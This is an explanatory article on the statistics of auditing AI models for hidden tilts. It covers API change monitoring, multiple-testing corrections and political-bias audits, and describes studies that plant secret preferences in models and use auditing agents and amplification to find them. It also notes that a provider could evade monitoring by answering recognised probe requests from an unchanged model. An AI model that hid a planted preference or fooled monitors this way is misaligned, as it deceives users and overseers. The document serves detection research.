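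The benchmark consists of 290 versions of five small open models, altered in ways such as removing some of the weights, adding random noise to the weights, and fine-tuning (further training) for 1 to 512 steps with one example per step. A method's score is the probability that it rates a comparison with an altered model higher than one with an unaltered model, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 on average, and a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

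The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Training a noticeable preference into a model would probably take many steps with either technique, which should make the change easier to detect.

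#### Unexplained changes in live services

The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were in models with publicly available weights, which any company can host. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

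Without confirmation, it is impossible to say how many of the 37 were real. The detection rule was strict, requiring the difference between one day's replies and the next to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. This makes false alarms unlikely, but the rule could have missed smaller changes.

At least one of the detected changes was probably harmless. The tokens differed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the provider had changed only how the system converts tokens into text.

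Many services can't be monitored this way, because only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also evade the method by recognising the monitoring requests and answering them from an unchanged copy of the model.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Evaluators can get similar sensitivity without log-probabilities by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper by Chauvin and colleagues, shows why such prompts work best at a temperature close to zero.

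The model divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.08. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to 52%, the two-point push described earlier. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update has 100 times the effect on the log-odds, and the share rises from 50% to 99.97%. A few answers at the lower temperature can therefore reveal a change that would take thousands of answers to detect at a temperature of 1.

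If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the model gives the same token before and after the update. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect unless the top tokens are tied. With an exact tie, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any kind of change.

Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations in the computation make effective ties fairly common. The researchers find them by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check uses three answers per prompt, or 15 in total.

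In a benchmark with nine open models, this method scored 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also uses only the answers scored 0.88 and cost $67, about 30 times as much. The method scored 0.87 on models altered by a single fine-tuning step.

These scores are for single comparisons, and an hourly monitor makes 8,760 of them a year. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. The researchers therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days when they monitored live services.

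A search for near-ties at 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one at 78% of the endpoints. The search left out expensive endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most capable models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

An earlier run tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Prompts that produce near-ties on one model rarely do so on another, so after a change like this the evaluator has to search for new prompts.

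### From an alarm to a tilt

An evaluator can use an alarm to decide when to run a directional test, such as comparing how often the old and new versions recommend A. The 37 suspected changes amount to about 0.9 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluator who tests for a tilt only after an alarm would run about one large test a year instead of 12 monthly ones. This would cut the number of answers needed by more than 90% and reduce the yearly risk of falsely reporting a tilt from 46% to about 5%.

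Most alarms from systems that monitor models for changes probably have nothing to do with a tilt. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a service 800 short requests per check and combines the evidence over time with a method related to betting. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a failed machine had forced it to switch to other hardware. Nearly every check of one model hosted by DeepInfra raised an alarm, and alarms that frequent are of little use for deciding when to test for a tilt.

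The size of the alarm signal does not reliably indicate the size of a tilt. Switching hardware can affect many tokens slightly without favouring anyone, while a new instruction about one product might barely affect the reply to the prompt "x".

Near-ties between two products could also help to show the direction of a change. Suppose the old version is nearly tied between A and B on 200 different questions. An unrelated update should shift about as many questions towards A as towards B, while one that favours A should shift more towards A. If 60% of such questions shift towards A, a test with 200 of them has about 80% power. Finding 200 near-ties could be difficult, and the result would not show how large the tilt is at the temperature users encounter.

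If an AI judge scores the answers, a change in scores may come from the judge instead of the model. An evaluator who has saved the old answers can have the current judge score both sets. For continuous monitoring, Li proposes regularly giving the judge a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Those answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method correctly identified the change in all 60 runs.

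A new tilt can appear without setting off an alarm. A provider could add an instruction that applies only to shopping questions, or send only those questions to another model, and the replies to "x" would stay the same. The consumer app can also change while the API does not. The altered instructions to Grok in 2025 affected the chatbot on X, so monitoring xAI's API might not have revealed them.

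Comparing a model with an earlier version cannot reveal a tilt that was there from the start. To find one, the evaluator needs a test with a built-in balance or an outside standard. If the evaluator doesn't know what the preference is about, they need a way to amplify it.

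## Searching for a preference whose subject is unknown

A model may favour one soft drink or one politician and be even-handed about everything else. If an evaluator doesn't know the subject and uses a general test, most prompts will be unrelated to that subject and will lower the average tilt. A model with a 20-point tilt on 5% of prompts and none on the rest has an average tilt of one point.

Detecting a one-point tilt from 50% takes about 19,600 prompts with one answer each. If the whole tilt comes from 5% of the prompts, it is 20 points on those prompts. An evaluator who knew which prompts they were would need only 49 of them, because a tilt 20 times larger takes 400 times fewer answers. Finding those 49 by drawing prompts at random and sorting them by subject would take about 980 draws.

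In general, suppose a tilt of δ percentage points affects a fraction *f* of prompts. The average tilt is *f*δ, so the numbers of random prompts needed are

$$n_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{19{,}600}{(f\delta)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{sorted}} = \frac{19{,}600}{f\,\delta^2}$$

Pooling all the answers therefore takes 1/*f* times as many random prompts as analysing the relevant ones separately, and 1/*f*² times as many as writing only relevant prompts. The table shows the numbers for a 20-point tilt.

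| Share of prompts affected | Average tilt | Prompts needed if pooled | Random prompts needed to find 49 relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 points | 1,225 | 245 |
| 5% | 1 point | 19,600 | 980 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 490,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 49 million | 49,000 |

A null result on general prompts is very weak evidence against a narrow preference. Even if a model chose A every time on 1% of prompts, the average tilt would be half a percentage point, and detecting it would take 78,400 prompts.

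Dilution also affects tests that use a model's internal activity. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute, such as the gender of a person in a text, from that activity. When every text mentioned the attribute, the probes separated the two groups almost perfectly in all six models tested. When only 30% of texts mentioned it, a probe ranked a text from one group above a text from the other 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

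Hai and Li calculate that with 300 texts, at least 5% to 6% must be relevant for a probe to detect anything. Even then, the best possible test has only 50% power, and by the same formula, 80% power requires a share of 8% to 9%. They advise evaluators to estimate the share of relevant text first and plan the sample size around it. If the sample is too small, evaluators should report a null result as "underpowered", not as a sign that the model is unbiased. A probe shows what information a model represents, not whether its answers favour anyone, but this advice applies equally to tests of answers.

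### Testing many candidate subjects

An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular subject can list many subjects and test each one. With 1,000 subjects and a 5% risk of a false positive on each, a model with no tilt would produce about 50 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, so each subject needs a p-value below 0.00005. This keeps the risk of any false positive in the whole search below 5%.

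The correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests* (Lazzeroni and Ray, 2010) shows that if the sample stays the same, a test's power falls from 80% to about 10%. To restore 80% power, the true tilt has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the new threshold, or 4.90 standard errors from zero instead of 2.80. The sample for each subject therefore has to grow by a factor of (4.90/2.80)², or about 3.06.

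| Candidate subjects | Threshold in standard errors | Sample multiplier | Relevant prompts per subject for a 20-point tilt | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 1.69 | 83 | 830 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 2.37 | 116 | 11,600 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 3.06 | 150 | 150,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 5.06 | 248 | 248 million |

The multiplier grows slowly because extreme results quickly become very improbable under a normal distribution. Lazzeroni and Ray wrote for geneticists, who can use one DNA sample for every test, so going from one million tests to ten million takes only 13% more participants. An evaluator of language models usually needs separate prompts for each subject. With 1,000 subjects, the correction triples the number of prompts needed for each one, and covering them all multiplies that number by 1,000.

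Testing subjects separately still requires far fewer prompts than pooling them. If each of the 1,000 subjects makes up 0.1% of prompts, 150,000 random prompts contain about 150 on each. A pooled test would need 49 million prompts to detect the same tilt.

Screening can halve the number of prompts again. The evaluator first tests every subject on 66 prompts at the usual 5% threshold. This test flags a subject with a 20-point tilt 90% of the time, and it also flags about 50 subjects without a tilt by chance. The evaluator then tests the 51 or so flagged subjects on 131 new prompts each and corrects for only 51 tests. The search takes about 73,000 prompts in total and still has about 80% power.

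#### Tolerating some false leads

An evaluator who can accept a few false leads can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported tilts that are false. In the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, the evaluator ranks the subjects by p-value, from smallest to largest. For 1,000 tests and a 5% rate, the evaluator finds the last subject whose p-value is no larger than its rank times 0.00005, then reports a tilt for that subject and every subject ranked before it.

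This reduces the required sample more when more subjects have a tilt. If only one does, its p-value generally has to be below 0.00005, the same as with Bonferroni. If 100 of the 1,000 subjects have equally large tilts, the threshold is about 0.004, and the sample multiplier falls from 3.06 to about 1.75. The evaluator would then report about 84 subjects, about four of them falsely. The method is therefore more useful for finding a model's many ordinary leanings than for finding a single case of covert steering.

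The two corrections gave quite different results in Hai and Li's data, where there was a real effect to detect in most of the tests. Of 216 tests, 162 were significant at the 5% level before correction. Benjamini–Hochberg kept 159 of these and Bonferroni kept 109.

Current bias audits use both. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a system that writes fictitious CVs to test hiring software, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all its p-values. *Computing Power and Sample Size for the False Discovery Rate* describes a software package for planning the sample size and works through a very similar problem, in which 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no variables truly differ from 50%.

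#### How broad each subject should be

Suppose one of the 1,000 candidate subjects is soft drinks, but the model's 20-point tilt is only on energy drinks, which make up a quarter of the soft-drink prompts. The average tilt across all soft-drink prompts is then five points. Detecting it takes 16 times as many prompts as detecting a 20-point tilt, or about 2,400 per subject after the correction. Searching all 1,000 subjects takes 2.4 million prompts.

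Splitting every subject into four would give 4,000 candidates and a slightly stricter threshold, but each candidate would need only about 170 prompts, for a total of 680,000. Splitting takes more prompts if the tilt covers all soft drinks, because the broad list would then need only 150,000. An evaluator looking for a preference for a single product should probably use narrow subjects, and one looking for a general political lean should use broad ones.

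#### A search in practice

Arcuschin and colleagues ran a search of this kind in their study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each task, they gave 30 applications to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to propose attributes that might influence a decision. They did not give o3 the tested models' answers, so it could not choose attributes based on chance patterns in them. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without.

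The search tested 30 to 190 attributes per model, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of applications for each attribute and a Bonferroni correction. With 1,600 pairs, 20% of which led to different decisions, a single test could have detected a shift of 3.1 points. At a significance threshold of 0.001, typical of the corrected tests, the smallest detectable shift was 4.6 points.

The researchers collected the answers in four to six stages. After each stage, they stopped testing attributes that already had very strong evidence or had almost no chance of becoming significant. They set a very strict significance threshold in the early stages and relaxed it later, which kept the repeated checks from adding false positives. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third.

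To check the method, researchers instructed Google's Gemma 3 27B to apply a secret bias in each of 40 test cases. The search found 34 of these biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because a filter removes any attribute the model seems to mention as a reason, not because it had too few answers.

The search can only find attributes that o3 proposes. Its proposals included some that earlier manual audits had not covered, such as formal writing and fluency in Spanish, but no statistical correction can make up for an attribute missing from the list. The results also varied somewhat from run to run. In five runs on the same model and task, the search found a gender bias every time and a bias towards proficient English four times. An evaluator could miss fewer attributes by combining lists from several models and from people who know the field.

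### What zero cases can rule out

Some behaviour is so distinctive that one case raises suspicion, for example when a chatbot inserts an advertisement into an answer about something else. An evaluator who reads 1,000 answers and finds no advertisement can put an upper limit on how often the chatbot does this, but can't conclude that it never does.

If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect.

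If an evaluator finds no cases in 1,000 answers, the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answers 12 million such questions a week would produce 36,000 advertisements. An evaluator has to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens once in 10,000.

The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but the limit depends on the subgroup's size. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are about soft drinks and none contains an advertisement, the rate for soft-drink questions could be as high as 6%.

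The limit is higher if the evaluator's method misses cases. If an AI judge detects only half of the advertisements, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Repeating prompts can raise it further. If certain prompts trigger the behaviour every time and others never do, 1,000 answers to ten prompts provide only ten independent trials, so up to 26% of prompts could be triggers.

The rule does not apply to a small tilt between two reasonable options, because no single answer would count as a case.

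### How often auditors find a planted preference

An evaluator can also let an AI agent choose the questions. The agent talks to the model, follows up on anything odd and reports what the model seems to favour. Researchers test how well this works with planted preferences: they train a known bias into a model and check whether the agent finds it.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one copy of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta with three billion parameters, and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. They chose versions that often revealed the preference when asked about favourite animals or soft drinks but almost never mentioned it otherwise. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about soft drinks. These preferences are much larger than a tilt of a few percentage points, but each affects only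 one narrow subject.

Two auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, each examined both models in 30 sessions. Petri normally looks for harmful behaviour such as deception, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to make it ask very short questions, such as "Name something you like", and restart the conversation after each reply, because a long conversation can mask a subtle preference. A session counted as a success only if the agent named the specific preference, so "The model seems to like animals" counted as a failure.

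Petri found the preferences for owls and Fanta in 37% and 33% of sessions, respectively. AuditBench Investigator found them in 13% and 17%. With only 30 sessions, these rates are imprecise. Petri's true rate for owls could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

Petri's rates may also be higher than an auditor could expect in practice. Its instructions stated that the model had a hidden preference. According to the paper, the agents received no hint about the category, but two of Petri's five sets of instructions listed animals, drinks and brands among the things to ask about. An evaluator examining an unknown model would not know that a preference existed or which categories to ask about.

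#### Why one positive session is not enough

If Petri finds a preference in 37% of sessions, it is almost certain to find it at least once in 30 sessions. But Talaei and colleagues show that a single session reporting a preference is not enough to flag a model. In about a quarter of sessions, across both models, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it was the only finding.

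At that rate, the chance of at least one "pro-nuclear" report is 76% in five sessions and more than 99.9% in 30. A rule that flags a model after any positive session would flag nearly every model with this quirk, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. One session can't show whether the finding is an artefact of the conversations or a mild tendency that the model really has.

Counting the sessions that name the same preference is more reliable, and the researchers report their results this way, but the counts have to be far enough apart to identify the planted preference. Before amplification, about ten of Petri's 30 sessions on the Fanta model named Fanta, and a quarter of 30 is seven or eight. An evaluator who didn't already know the planted preference could not have identified it from these numbers.

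An evaluator needs about 110 sessions to show that a preference appearing in 37% of sessions exceeds a background rate of 25%. If the preference appears in 70% of sessions, ten sessions are enough. The evaluator can estimate the background rate by running the same auditor on the unmodified model, since a quirk that existed before the modification should appear in both models.

### Amplifying the preference before the search

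Distill to Detect, a method developed by Talaei and colleagues, makes a hidden preference show up on more prompts, so the evaluator doesn't have to find the few relevant ones. The method compares the suspect model with its base model. A test for any change could show that the two models differ, but not what the difference is about.

The evaluator attaches a small trainable component, called a cartridge, to the base model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The cartridge works like a short text placed before every prompt, except that it consists of numbers instead of words. The evaluator trains it on 5,000 ordinary requests unrelated to the preference, until the base model with the cartridge imitates the suspect model's token probabilities as closely as possible.

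The cartridge has about four million parameters, compared with three billion in the model, so it is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models. It learns mainly the strongest and most consistent difference, which in these models was the preference. It mostly leaves out the many small, scattered changes that kept the preference from appearing on unrelated prompts, because they are harder to compress. The combined model therefore shows the preference more openly than the suspect model does.

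An analysis of the owl model supports this explanation. The researchers split the difference between the suspect and base models into components, ordered by importance. The top eight contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total difference.

The auditors then examined the amplified models, again in 30 sessions each.

| Planted preference | Auditor | Found before amplification | Found after amplification |
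|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |

Three of the four increases are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The fourth, from 13% to 30%, is a rise from four sessions to nine and is not statistically significant. The 100% detection rate comes from only 30 sessions, so by the rule of three the auditor could still miss the preference up to 10% of the time.

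The cartridge's small size seems essential. When the researchers trained a full copy of the model in the same way, it named Fanta in 74% of its answers about soft drinks, but Petri found the preference in only 47% of sessions, the same rate as with LoRA. For owls, both methods gave lower rates than the original model. The researchers attribute this to the larger copies also learning to keep the preference out of unrelated answers.

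A cartridge can also be too small to learn the preference. The researchers tried sizes equivalent to 4 to 64 tokens of text, and 16 worked best. An evaluator who doesn't know the best size can try several, but taking the highest detection rate across them also makes false findings more likely, so the evaluator should run the same procedure on the unmodified model.

The method still worked after further training on an unrelated task. The researchers trained an owl model on mathematics problems until its score on a mathematics test rose from 68.5% to 78.5%. Petri then found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. Results were weaker on Qwen3, a four-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. Amplification raised Petri's detection rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so Petri still missed the preference in most sessions.

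Amplification can suggest a subject, but it does not show how large the tilt is in the original model, so the evaluator has to test the subject there with new prompts. If the tilt is large, this takes few prompts, because only one candidate is left and the evaluator doesn't need to correct for many tests. For example, 49 prompts are enough to detect a 20-point tilt from an even split.

For a two-point tilt, confirmation would again take 4,900 answers, and amplification might never identify the subject. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that a very weak preference may change the token probabilities too little for a cartridge to pick up. They consider such a small deviation unlikely to affect the model's behaviour, but it could still change many answers in a popular product.

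The experiments also covered only two simple preferences, both planted in the same general way, in models that are tiny by current standards. Political framing or demographic stereotypes may involve many changes in wording instead of one favoured name, and the researchers expect the method to be less effective on biases spread out like this.

The method requires the base model's weights and the suspect model's token probabilities. A company that buys a customised version of an open model could have both. An outside evaluator of a commercial chatbot usually has neither, so must rely on choosing the right subjects and collecting enough answers on each.

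## What audits of political slant and value judgements were large enough to detect

Evaluators already know to look for political slant, so they can use every answer they collect to test for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and several university groups have published large audits since 2025, and the size of each audit limits how small a tilt it could detect. The calculations below again use a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, and they assume a standard deviation where the published results don't give one.

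### Scores that measure bias but not its direction

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested, graded every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalised five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

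For GPT-4o, a 30% reduction is 0.032. All the models answered the same prompts, so the comparison is paired. If the differences between two models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an evaluation with 500 unrelated prompts can detect an average difference of 0.025. The five prompts on each topic are probably similar, and a correlation of 0.2 among their differences would raise the smallest detectable difference to 0.034. The reported reduction is therefore about the smallest this evaluation could reliably detect. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about ten times as many topics.

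The score doesn't show which side an answer favours. An evaluator can look for a direction by comparing scores on liberal and conservative prompts. OpenAI reports that strongly charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did, but each side has only about 100 charged prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and vary independently, the smallest detectable difference between the two sides is 0.08, which is three quarters of GPT-4o's average score.

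#### A rate over all traffic

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of all responses are about politics, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased, and if 0.1% are about politics, up to 10% of the political ones could be. OpenAI attributes the low overall rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

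The estimate also counts only answers that look biased individually, so it could miss a small tilt made up of reasonable answers.

#### Gaps of one to three points between models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts. The prompts in each pair make a request on one topic from opposing political perspectives, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence.

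Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. If each score is the share of pairs that passed, and the pairs are independent, the smallest detectable gap between two models near 95% is about 2.5 points. With nine pairs on each topic and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the smallest detectable gap rises to 3.3 points.

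The table shows how many standard errors separate the top four models. The threshold for significance is again 1.96.

| Models compared | Gap | Standard errors, unrelated pairs | Standard errors, grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 points | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 points | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 points | 2.4 | 1.8 |
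| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 1 point | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 point | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 point | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The three-point gap remains significant after accounting for the grouping, as long as the correlation within groups is no higher than about 0.34. The two-point gaps are borderline, and the one-point gaps are not significant with or without the grouping. Analysing the differences pair by pair could help somewhat. If two models' results on the same pairs have a correlation of 0.3, both two-point gaps become significant, but neither would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible comparisons among six models. The published scores are also rounded, so a one-point gap could really be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly two. Anthropic rightly treats the four models as similarly even-handed, and warns that results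 may vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest.

The choice of grader matters as much as the sample size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. The six models' average score is about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of judgements, which is more than the spread between the top four models' scores.

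An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded responses to 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude differed most as graders on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed them. A check of this size can reveal a disagreement that large, but it can't confirm the order of the top four models. Even if it covered 250 full pairs, the smallest detectable gap between two models scoring near 95% would be 5.7 points.

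Like OpenAI's score, the even-handedness score does not show which side a model favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on about 81 of the 1,350 pairs, and its score would be 94% whether all 81 favoured the left or half favoured each side. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so another evaluator could record which side received the better answer in each uneven pair. If the pairs are unrelated, that test could detect a net lean (the share of pairs favouring one side minus the share favouring the other) of about 1.9 percentage points.

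Results for newer models are similar. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two-point rise from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is too small to show an improvement once the pairs are grouped by topic.

Comparing training methods with the prompt pairs adds another source of noise, because two training runs with the same method can produce slightly different models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) therefore repeats its training and testing with five random seeds. If runs with the same method have a standard deviation of one point, five runs per method can detect a gap of about two points, and adding pairs wouldn't make smaller gaps detectable.

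### Slant as people perceive it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a slant, though Republicans perceived a stronger one.

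Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports 180,126 judgements in total. If they were spread evenly, there were about 250 per model on each topic and 7,500 per model overall. For a yes-or-no judgement that splits evenly, the smallest detectable tilt in one model is about nine percentage points on a single topic and 1.6 points overall.

A negative slant score in the study means that people saw a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. If the scale runs from −1 to +1 and half of all judgements are "no slant", the minimum detectable effect is about 0.02 overall and 0.13 on a single topic. Gemini's average is therefore at the limit of what the study could detect. Its "no slant" result on 21 of 30 topics is weak evidence of neutrality, because the study could easily have missed a slant of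 0.10 on any of them.

Harrison also reports that people perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. That ratio is unstable because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a small change in that average could double or halve the ratio.

More ratings make the score of a particular answer more precise, but they don't show what the model would have written on another attempt. Suppose each model answered each question once, and the perceived slant of an answer typically varies by 0.2 between attempts. With 30 answers per model, the smallest detectable slant in the model's usual behaviour is about 0.10, five times the figure for those particular answers. The result for o3 is large enough to be convincing even by this standard.

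Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used many more answers per model. They took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged, and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write three more versions, one for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 Americans stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

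The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the liberal side's average from the conservative side's, so a negative number means liberals approved more.

| Answers from | Conservative approval minus liberal approval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | −0.01 |

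Each row rests on about 3,700 ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two sides are equally large, the study could detect a difference of about 0.03 for these particular answers. Allowing for variation of 0.2 between answers, as before, raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.05. The first four models exceed this, though Claude and Gemini only narrowly. On a single issue, with about 93 ratings from each side, the smallest detectable difference is 0.12 even before allowing for variation between answers.

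Conservatives and liberals approved of the balanced version almost equally. If conservatives disliked AI more in general, they would have rated that version lower too, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the gaps for the other answers.

Grok's results differ greatly between audits. Anthropic rated Grok 4 as 96% even-handed. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok as the most left-slanted of the major models in a later round of the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, which covered models released by late summer 2025. In the 2026 study, Grok 4.1 had almost no average lean. Each of these audits was large enough to detect a big lean, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The audits also used different versions of Grok and different questions. Anthropic tested whether Grok helps both sides equally when they ask, while the survey tested how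 it answers a neutral question.

Hall also objects to AI companies grading their own models, partly because the survey found that AI judges' ratings often differ from people's. A larger sample wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because public perception and a written standard of fairness are different measures.

### Opposite leanings that cancel

Grok 4.1 and the balanced answers have the same average of −0.01, but Grok's results from opposite leanings that cancelled out. Its answers pleased liberals more on issues such as abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The balanced answers came closest to the researchers' ideal of high and equal approval on 60% of the 20 issues, and Grok's on none.

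Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* that a model's liberal and conservative answers often cancel out when averaged over all questions. They told 31 models to pretend to be American voters and answer 46 questions from a national election survey, on subjects such as abortion, guns and healthcare. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police.

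The topic scores are imprecise because each topic has only about six questions. Suppose a model had no leaning, so that each answer was equally likely to be liberal or conservative. With eight topics of six questions each, there would still be an 86% chance that at least five of the six answers went the same way on at least one topic. The models' answers were stable when the researchers repeated the questions, so their positions on these 46 questions are real, but how they would answer other questions about gun control is much less certain.

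The researchers also measure inconsistency as the variance of the answers, with conservative ones coded as +1 and liberal ones as −1. This variance is 1 minus the square of the average, so a model whose answers split evenly always gets the maximum. It can't distinguish a model with opposite leanings on different topics from one with mixed answers on every topic. The topic scores are better evidence that opposite leanings cancel out.

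An evaluator can test directly for tilts that cancel across topics by dividing the measured tilt on each topic by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. Squaring removes the sign, so tilts in opposite directions no longer cancel. With 20 topics and no true tilt on any of them, the sum averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator collects 250 independent answers on each of 20 topics, or 5,000 in total. The overall average can detect a two-point tilt if it goes the same way on every topic. If the answers instead tilt left on ten topics and equally far right on the other ten, the tilts cancel out in the average, however many answers the evaluator collects. A test that sums the squared measured tilts across topics detects that pattern 80% of the time when each tilt is about 3.2 points. Identifying which topics are responsible takes more answers,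 because a test of one topic with 250 answers can detect only tilts of about nine points or more.

### Slant that depends on who is asking

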